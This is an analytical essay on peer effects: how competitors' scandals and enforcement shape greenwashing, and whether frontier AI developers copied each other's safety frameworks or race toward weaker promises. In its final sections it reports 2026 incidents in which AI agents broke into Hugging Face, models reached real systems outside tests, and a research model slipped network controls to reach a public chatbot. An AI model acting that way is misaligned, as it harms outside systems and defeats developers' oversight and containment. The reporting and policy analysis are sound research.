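In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025) examined how a serious environmental or social incident at a close competitor affected a company's market value relative to its assets. Their sample has 10,599 yearly observations of American companies that had no serious incident of their own between 2007 and 2019. They identified each company's five closest competitors from the product descriptions that Hoberg and Phillips compiled.

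After a competitor's scandal, firms with high CSR ratings lost 3.2% more of their value than firms with low ratings. The estimates imply that a highly rated firm is normally worth about 2.5% more than a poorly rated one, so the scandal erases the whole advantage. Firms with average ratings had no clear loss. The damage lasted about two years and was greater when the disgraced competitor had been well regarded, in highly competitive industries, and where products were standardised, as with cement.

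Customers seem to have played a part. Sales at the highly rated firms grew about 3.3 percentage points more slowly than at the poorly rated ones, and large investors reduced their holdings. Incidents at more distant competitors had no such effect, so a general industry slump is a less likely explanation. Akbar and colleagues also used the number of analysts following a firm's competitors as an instrument, since analysts help uncover misconduct. The result was in the same direction but significant only at the 10% level, and analysts may affect how investors value an industry in other ways.

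A high CSR rating does not prove that a company is honest. KLD, which produces the ratings, gives credit for some policies and reports as well as for conduct, so investors may have had good reason to doubt some of these firms. Most of the incidents were also probably not greenwashing in the narrow sense. Still, the study suggests that a scandal reduces trust in responsible firms, even though those firms might have hoped to gain customers from it.

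The Volkswagen scandal is a clearer case of deception. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of fitting American diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in official tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the scandal also hurt other German carmakers, reducing what buyers would pay for their vehicles by an average of $2,057 and their annual sales by 34.6%.

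An earlier version of the study, from 2017, estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Some former Volkswagen customers did switch to these brands, as one would expect if exposure rewards rivals. But the damage to German cars' reputation outweighed this gain, and buyers were also turning away from diesel. Suspicion of other German carmakers had some basis, since Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions.

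These results help explain why competitors might not report each other's false claims. If Birch exposes Alder, it may win some of Alder's customers but lose other customers who now distrust all cement makers. Birch might do better to complain quietly to a regulator, or to support an industry body that checks claims before a scandal breaks.

### Inspections and fines

Two recent Chinese studies suggest that enforcement reduces greenwashing. Wang Jiani, Chen Hualing and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which environmental officials inspect companies chosen at random. Using data on listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2010 to 2023, they found that the system reduced greenwashing among firms on the government's list of key polluters. Those firms published better environmental information and developed more green technology. The effect was stronger where analysts, the public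 and local government paid less attention, so inspections may partly make up for a lack of other scrutiny.

Zhang, Wang and Song (2026) studied government environmental supervision more generally, in listed companies from 2008 to 2023. Supervision reduced greenwashing in ESG reports and increased real environmental action, and both effects were stronger in competitive markets. Environmental subsidies weakened the effect on real action. In the formal models, strict enforcement could discourage real effort along with false claims, but that did not happen here. But officials may supervise more closely in places that are already becoming cleaner, which would make supervision look more effective than it is.

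Li, Wen and colleagues compared enforcement with other measures in their simulation:

| Measure | Share of firms AI washing |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Inspections and fines | 28% |
| Customers who learn faster | 18% |
| Public blacklist and credit ratings | 12% |
| All three | 8% |

Enforcement looks like the weakest single measure, but the simulated penalty was mild. Inspectors came every ten periods and fined exaggerators half of one period's profit. Even a firm caught at every inspection would lose only about 5% of its profits, apart from any damage to its reputation. A larger fine could easily change the ranking.

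### Disclosure and verification

Requiring companies to write more about the environment may just give them more room to exaggerate. A common format for required figures is more promising because it lets customers and competitors compare them. The best evidence for this is Tomar's study of American factories, whose emissions fell after comparable data became public. But Tomar measured emissions, not the honesty of advertising, and there is little direct evidence that standard formats reduce greenwashing.

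Ratings can help outsiders use the information. Wang, Hao and Sun found that ESG ratings reduced the benefit companies gained from green hype. A rating agency that relies on companies' own claims could presumably be fooled too, so this protection depends on the quality of the agency's data.

Greenwashing fell among the neighbours of China's certified green factories, which suggests that outside verification can influence more firms than the ones that pass. *How Do Green Benchmarks Drive Broad Reductions in Corporate Greenwashing* attributes the drop to competition, learning and networks between firms. The effect was stronger among manufacturers, state-owned companies and firms in areas with weak environmental regulation, and it also reached the certified firms' suppliers and customers.

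In New York's emissions tests, drivers chose the garage, and competition made garages more lenient. Verification can go wrong in the same way elsewhere, so any scheme that lets companies choose and pay their own verifier needs someone to check the verifiers.

### When monitoring backfires

Better monitoring can increase greenwashing at first, as happened when China expanded its air-quality network. The government extended automatic monitoring to 74 cities in 2012, 116 more in 2013 and another 177 in 2014. The stations sent their readings straight to the central government and the public, which made it harder for local officials to alter them. *Going green or greenwashing* compared firms in cities that joined the network earlier with firms in cities that joined later, using 11,492 yearly observations of 1,330 companies.

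After monitoring began, a typical firm's disclosure in those cities rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation (0.103) relative to its performance. Disclosure scores went up, while performance scores did not change significantly. The study describes this as a 10.3% increase in greenwashing, but the figure is not a percentage change, and some of the extra disclosure may have been accurate.

Firms farther from a monitoring station had larger gaps, perhaps because they felt less watched. The increase was clearest among private companies and outside heavily polluting industries. Heavy polluters already had to worry about inspectors, while light polluters could improve their image cheaply and with little risk.

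The effect was strongest in the second year, weakened from the third and disappeared after the fourth. The study suggests that greater openness eventually discouraged exaggeration. This conclusion is less certain than the initial rise, because every city was in the network by the end of 2014, leaving no unmonitored firms for comparison. The gap between early and late cities could have closed because firms in the late cities had started to exaggerate too.

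Monitors that can identify the company responsible should work better than those that measure a whole city's air. Digital records may help identify that company. *Going green or greenwashing* found less greenwashing among firms that had digitised their operations, and *Digital Ripples in Industries* (2025) argues that digitisation by a firm's peers also reduces the firm's own greenwashing.

Pressure on firms that can't afford to improve may backfire in a similar way. In Wang, Zhou and He's study of green finance, customers in the pilot zones pushed suppliers outside them into greenwashing, particularly where business relationships were unstable and media coverage was limited. A cement supplier has less reason to lie if the customer demanding cleaner cement also helps pay for a new kiln.

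### The rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting vague claims. Its 2024 directive, Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition, bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that offsets make a product carbon neutral, and sustainability labels backed by neither a certification scheme nor a public authority. Member states must apply these rules from 27 September 2026.

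A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have their environmental claims independently verified before publishing them. Negotiations stopped in June 2025 after the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. In December 2025 negotiators also agreed to limit the EU's mandatory sustainability reporting rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover.

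Britain has concentrated on enforcement. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These powers cover misleading environmental claims. The ASA, which ruled against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry, cannot impose fines. A separate rule, in force since May 2024, requires financial firms' sustainability claims to be fair, clear and not misleading.

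Federal rules in the United States are weaker. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. Its Green Guides explain how it judges environmental claims, but they are not binding and date from 2012. The commission began reviewing them in December 2022 and had not published a new version three years later. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it the next month because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

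California has gone further with a 2023 law that requires companies doing business in the state with annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, starting in 2026, and have the figures independently checked. Because the law covers companies based elsewhere, it could give researchers another chance to see whether firms change their claims once their rivals must publish comparable, verified numbers.

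## Have frontier AI developers copied one another's safety policies?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also publish claims that resemble their rivals'. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards a company promises to apply. The frameworks have similar outlines and, in a few places, nearly the same wording. The companies may have copied each other, but governments also asked them for such policies, and some of the companies had the same advisers.

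Before they published safety frameworks, AI companies published lists of principles that resembled one another. Google and Microsoft both issued AI principles in 2018, and many other companies followed. The lists usually included fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Hardly anyone opposes these, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who copied whom. Safety frameworks are more specific, so researchers have more to compare.

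### Frameworks and system cards

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), a framework consists mainly of what the writer Holden Karnofsky called "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI also promises safeguards during the development of such a model.

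Most frameworks also cover how the company will test its models and who will oversee its decisions. Nearly all cover the security of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

A system card is a report on a particular model, usually published when the company releases it. It describes the dangers the company considered, the safeguards it applied and the results of its tests, including any it promised in its framework. Researchers at Google proposed shorter documents called model cards in 2019, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before the first framework. Anthropic called its own reports model cards until 2025, when it switched to OpenAI's term, which looks like imitation, though only of the name.

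### Who published first

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the list of versions kept by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had developed it with METR, which published a broader proposal for such policies later that month. Other companies and several governments followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
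| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| Later in 2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks |
| Early 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI (in draft) publish frameworks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes its second version |
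| July 2025 | The EU publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which makes frameworks compulsory for large developers; Google DeepMind publishes its third version |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its third version |
| August 2026 | OpenAI is rewriting its framework |

Four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, explain what they would do if a model reached one, and publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks that year.

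Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework when Zhang and colleagues counted. They included France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Chinese developers have made more general promises together. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a full framework as an example for developers. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. The leading Chinese companies have not yet published frameworks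 of their own, although they have had both foreign and domestic examples to copy.

### What the texts share

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
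| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements found in all twelve frameworks would appear in almost any corporate risk policy. Thresholds are more distinctive, and Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA don't have any that meet METR's definition. The dangers the frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

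However, companies set different thresholds. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's first threshold for automated research was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career assistant, and Amazon's was one that could replace human researchers altogether. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a test. Cohere left out the danger of models acting autonomously because it considered the research too immature.

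The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that companies used similar methods but differed in how often they tested models, how much margin they left below a threshold, and how strongly they would respond if a model crossed it. Zhang and colleagues cite an Oxford comparison that found the policies increasingly similar in overall structure but different in their terms and level of detail.

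Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would score 54%. If all the companies had copied a single text, the two figures would be the same. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, so even it lacked many provisions that its rivals had.

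Some features have hardly spread. Anthropic's first policy included a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named role responsible for the policy. More than two years later, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such a role in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned something similar. Appointing one person costs little compared with securing a model against foreign spies, and rivals could easily see that Anthropic had done it. Companies seem to have adopted the general idea of a framework much more readily than this part of it.

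### Matching passages

A few of the passages that METR quotes are much closer than a shared outline would require:

| One framework | Another framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware" | Microsoft: "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware" |
| OpenAI: "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Microsoft: "develop a highly dangerous novel threat" |
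| OpenAI: "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Microsoft: "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" |
| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Magic: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling" |
| Google DeepMind: "Critical Capability Levels" | Amazon: "Critical Capability Thresholds" |

Microsoft is unlikely to have arrived at the first phrase independently. Security experts often use the term "zero-day", which means a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but they would not usually put "novel", "exploit chains" and "complex malware" together in that order. Someone at Microsoft probably read Anthropic's policy, or both companies used the same earlier text.

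METR mostly quotes the versions of the policies in force in December 2025, so its quotations don't show who wrote a phrase first. Anthropic's record of changes describes the revisions of March and May 2025 without mentioning the passage on cyberattacks, so the passage probably dates from the October 2024 version. Microsoft published its framework about four months after that version, so it could have borrowed the passage from Anthropic.

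The order is less clear for the phrase "effective scaling", which refers to growth in computing power after allowing for better algorithms. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, published its policy in July 2024. Anthropic published the second version of its policy that October and revised its thresholds for automated research in March 2025. If the phrase was new in either of those versions, Magic used it first, and any copying would have been by the larger company.

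Stelling and colleagues noticed another match, between OpenAI and Meta. Both decide which dangers to cover by asking whether a risk is plausible, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta published its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI published its second version in April. OpenAI may therefore have followed Meta on these criteria, although it published its first framework more than a year before Meta did.

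Microsoft's framework may resemble OpenAI's because Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and sells access to its models, which gave Microsoft's staff good reason to know OpenAI's framework well. That would still be influence between companies, but it would differ from copying a competitor to avoid falling behind.

These matches are good evidence that companies sometimes reused each other's language or drew on the same source. But they are short passages from long documents, and a company may copy a definition after deciding to write a framework for other reasons.

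### What the companies say about their influence

Anthropic said it meant the second version of its safety policy to "serve as a prototype for other companies". When it released the third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". As evidence, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind actually took eight months.

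Anthropic, which would get the credit, bases this claim on the order of events. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also state that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they don't name the companies or give evidence. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) instead credits OpenAI with influence over other developers. Drafts or testimony from a company that adopted its policy later would be more convincing than any of these statements.

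Anthropic's 2026 policy also commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost. This is close to information-based imitation, because it depends on evidence that the rival's method works. It could also produce an unusually clear peer effect if Anthropic ever names the rival and the safeguard it has matched.

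### Pressure from governments

Government pressure began almost as early as the frameworks did. Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI published its framework the month after the summit, so it followed both that request and Anthropic's example.

The Seoul commitments explain the later frameworks even better. Most of the companies that published in 2025 did so within weeks of the Paris summit, as one would expect if they were working to a deadline. All twelve companies in METR's comparison had signed the commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed them nor published a framework. But companies already willing to write a framework were also more likely to sign, so signing can't explain all of this difference. The pressure to publish was also fairly weak, since eight signatories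 published nothing.

Governments can also pass on what companies have already written. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then. If their ideas shaped the Seoul commitments, and Amazon later wrote its own framework to meet them, Amazon followed its competitors even if nobody there read their policies.

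The same thing happened with legislation. CSIS found that, among state bills on frontier AI, the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The next year he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

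Lawmakers copy each other too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text as California's SB 53, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that it inspired the laws in both New York and Illinois.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, a company's framework should cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the EU published the code. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of dangers it had tracked since 2023. That two such close competitors moved in opposite directions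 within six months suggests that neither copying nor regulation is a very strong force.

Three developers' policies address models used internally, and this similarity could be due to regulation rather than copying. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frameworks to cover internal use. That same month, Google DeepMind published a framework that required a review before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included its own safeguards for internal use.

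From 2026, then, a new framework from a large American developer is poor evidence of imitation. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's reasons are easier to separate because it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Researchers could study voluntary imitation by focusing on the parts of that policy that go beyond the law.

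### Shared advisers, evaluators and staff

METR has been involved at several points in the spread of frameworks. It helped develop Anthropic's first policy and published its own proposal within weeks. Its *Published company policies* page includes example drafts and an offer to help companies that are considering a framework. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules. Any company starting to write a framework can conveniently find other companies' texts collected in METR's comparisons, which date back to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

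METR's influence could therefore explain some of the resemblance between companies, and even between companies and regulators, though METR did not necessarily write any of the matching passages. Researchers would have to compare its drafts and advice with each framework to find out, and most of that advice is presumably private.

SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' scores, helped to write the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42's framework came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. An adviser that also grades frameworks can make them more alike by helping to write them and by rewarding companies that adopt the features it recommends.

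A report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND is another common source. Google DeepMind refers to its security levels, Magic based its planned security measures on the report's recommendations, and Anthropic cites it when explaining which protections Anthropic cannot provide. Leading developers also exchange information directly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2024 the forum published its own analysis of what safety frameworks contain.

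People also carry ideas between organisations. Karnofsky, who described if-then commitments in general terms, later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who both contributed to the Carnegie report on SB 53, have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Those two moves came too late to explain the early frameworks, but they show how few people work on these policies. DiMaggio and Powell would call any resemblance that such moves produce normative isomorphism.

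Safety cases could have spread this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires one before it releases a model that has reached a dangerous threshold. A year later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave guidelines for making similar arguments during training. OpenAI refers to aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases were already common, and AI safety researchers had been recommending them for some time, so it might not have taken the idea from Google DeepMind.

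Companies also revise their policies in response to their own experience. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began its latest revision after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. If other developers now tighten their rules on cyberattacks, they may be copying OpenAI or may have found similar abilities in their own models.

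### Looking for a causal test

No published study appears to have measured a peer effect among these companies. Comparisons of the frameworks describe what they have in common or grade them, but don't estimate what any company would have written if its rivals had published nothing. The reflection problem applies here as it does to environmental claims, and the sample is tiny. Twelve companies published frameworks in 18 months, more than half of them shortly before or after one summit. The methods that worked for thousands of listed firms would therefore be of little use.

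Tracing the wording would be more practical. Researchers could collect every dated version of every framework, along with the government texts, METR's drafts and the RAND report, and find where each unusual phrase first appeared. A phrase that appeared in one company's policy and later in a rival's, but in none of the shared sources, would be good evidence of direct copying. Interviews with the later policy's writers could help establish whether the earlier policy had changed their decisions or only supplied convenient language.

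Researchers could also watch whether other developers adopt Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which the company grades itself. The roadmap contains much more detail than current laws require. If other developers start to publish roadmaps before any government asks for them, imitation will be a more likely explanation than it was for most of the frameworks. Researchers would still need to check whether the companies had shared an adviser. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced at the same time, are a poor test because, as Williams and Freund point out, they resemble reports that developers must already provide under SB 53 and the EU code.

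## Does racing make AI developers' safety promises stronger or weaker?

If AI developers respond to one another's safety policies, competition could strengthen or weaken those policies. Rivals might match a company that tightens its safeguards, for fear of looking careless, or one that drops them, for fear of falling behind. People in the industry call these possibilities a race to the top and a race to the bottom.

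### The case for a race to the top

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can spread safety practices, an idea he says led to the company's founding. He writes that other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its public analyses of risk can improve oversight by society. In his account, responsible practices also attract talented staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done this, he writes, "other companies become much more interested in X", where X is the practice.

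He does not mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that his own approach involves a tension. A leading company has more influence in raising other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei doesn't name any practice that spread through recruitment, or any company that adopted one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) offers a little outside support for the idea that staff can press a developer to be careful. In it, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. Several senior safety staff had already left.

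Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which may lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and this leads others to race too. If its safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, bringing rivals up to the same standard does little to make up for the extra speed.

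### The case for a race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turns the pessimistic account into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

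The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, every team settles on

safety = μ ÷ (number of teams × e)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

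| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by taking risks with its own AI. The race is safer when skill decides more of the outcome (a larger μ), because skimping on safety then helps a team less.

In this model, knowing more about rivals raises the chance of disaster. If all the teams' skills are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e. If it went higher, the team behind would cut its own safety to overtake. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

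The model assumes that safety only ever slows a team down, which is exactly what Amodei disputes. A small change shows how much depends on this. Suppose that careful companies attract better staff and customers, and so recover a fraction r of what safety costs them in the race. The formula then becomes

safety = μ ÷ (number of teams × e × (1 − r))

If careful teams recover half of what they give up for safety, five teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If they recover all of it, every team chooses full safety. Amodei and the pessimists therefore disagree largely about r, the share that careful teams recover, which nobody has measured.

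In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that customers, courts and regulators all give companies some reason to build safe products, but that competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety. Each company might prefer that all of them were careful, yet fear being the only one that is. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other to reciprocate, when a company loses little by being the only careful one, and when it gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.

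Many people inside the industry think being careful alone puts a company at a disadvantage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories were describing their own employers, but they were also arguing for a policy. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace.

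### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies explicitly allow for competitive pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with the same dangerous ability but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

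The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if anyone who wants dangerous help can get it elsewhere. That can be true for each company and still produce a bad result for the industry. Suppose five developers each relax a safeguard after deciding that doing so would raise the overall risk by only 2%. Together they would raise it by about 10%.

The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, because companies with such a clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer could still pull everyone else's standard down to just above its own.

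Anthropic reserved this freedom before OpenAI did. Its October 2024 policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's clause, published six months later, has a similar structure, and OpenAI may have copied the exemption. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

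Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in a new version of its policy. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

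This is close to the 2016 model's prediction that, when teams know each other's positions, only the leader can be careful without losing the race. Rivals can still make Anthropic's policy stricter, because the company promises to match better safeguards, but it no longer promises to stop while they continue.

Laws that require published frameworks may make some promises harder to withdraw. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Those practices are presumably the easiest to relax. OpenAI has been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August, so its clause on rivals may change.

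### Pauses in the second half of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training twice. These decisions are a better test of the two accounts than the policies, because they show what the companies did.

| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run, until further notice | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
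| 2 September | Anthropic | Some training | Break-ins by AI agents |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for getting the right results. Alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends.

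OpenAI's first pause was not an attempt to match Anthropic. According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not name any rival, and attributes the decision to a July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early evidence that Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

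OpenAI's written promise seems to have mattered. On 7 August the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that rivals were pressing ahead and that stopping alone would achieve little, but it stopped anyway, at least for a while.

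Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. This order fits a race to the top led by OpenAI, but Anthropic also had its own reason to pause. Its review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs had found three incidents in which its models reached real systems outside the test, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Both companies had discovered the same kind of problem in the same summer, so they might have paused even if neither had been watching the other.

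By September the two companies were openly discussing each other's pace. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. A few days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

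Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic because it was winning the race and preparing to go public, and a company in that position has less to fear from a general slowdown than those trying to catch up. He agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money makes the risks worse, but he does not want AI companies to regulate themselves.

OpenAI's second pause again followed an incident. On 20 September, a research model exploited a gap in the network controls around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. In August, OpenAI had aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying activity. This time the alarm went off within 15 minutes, and the review team received it three minutes later. 千龙网 reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by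 late October the company had resumed frontier training with tighter security and no internet access.

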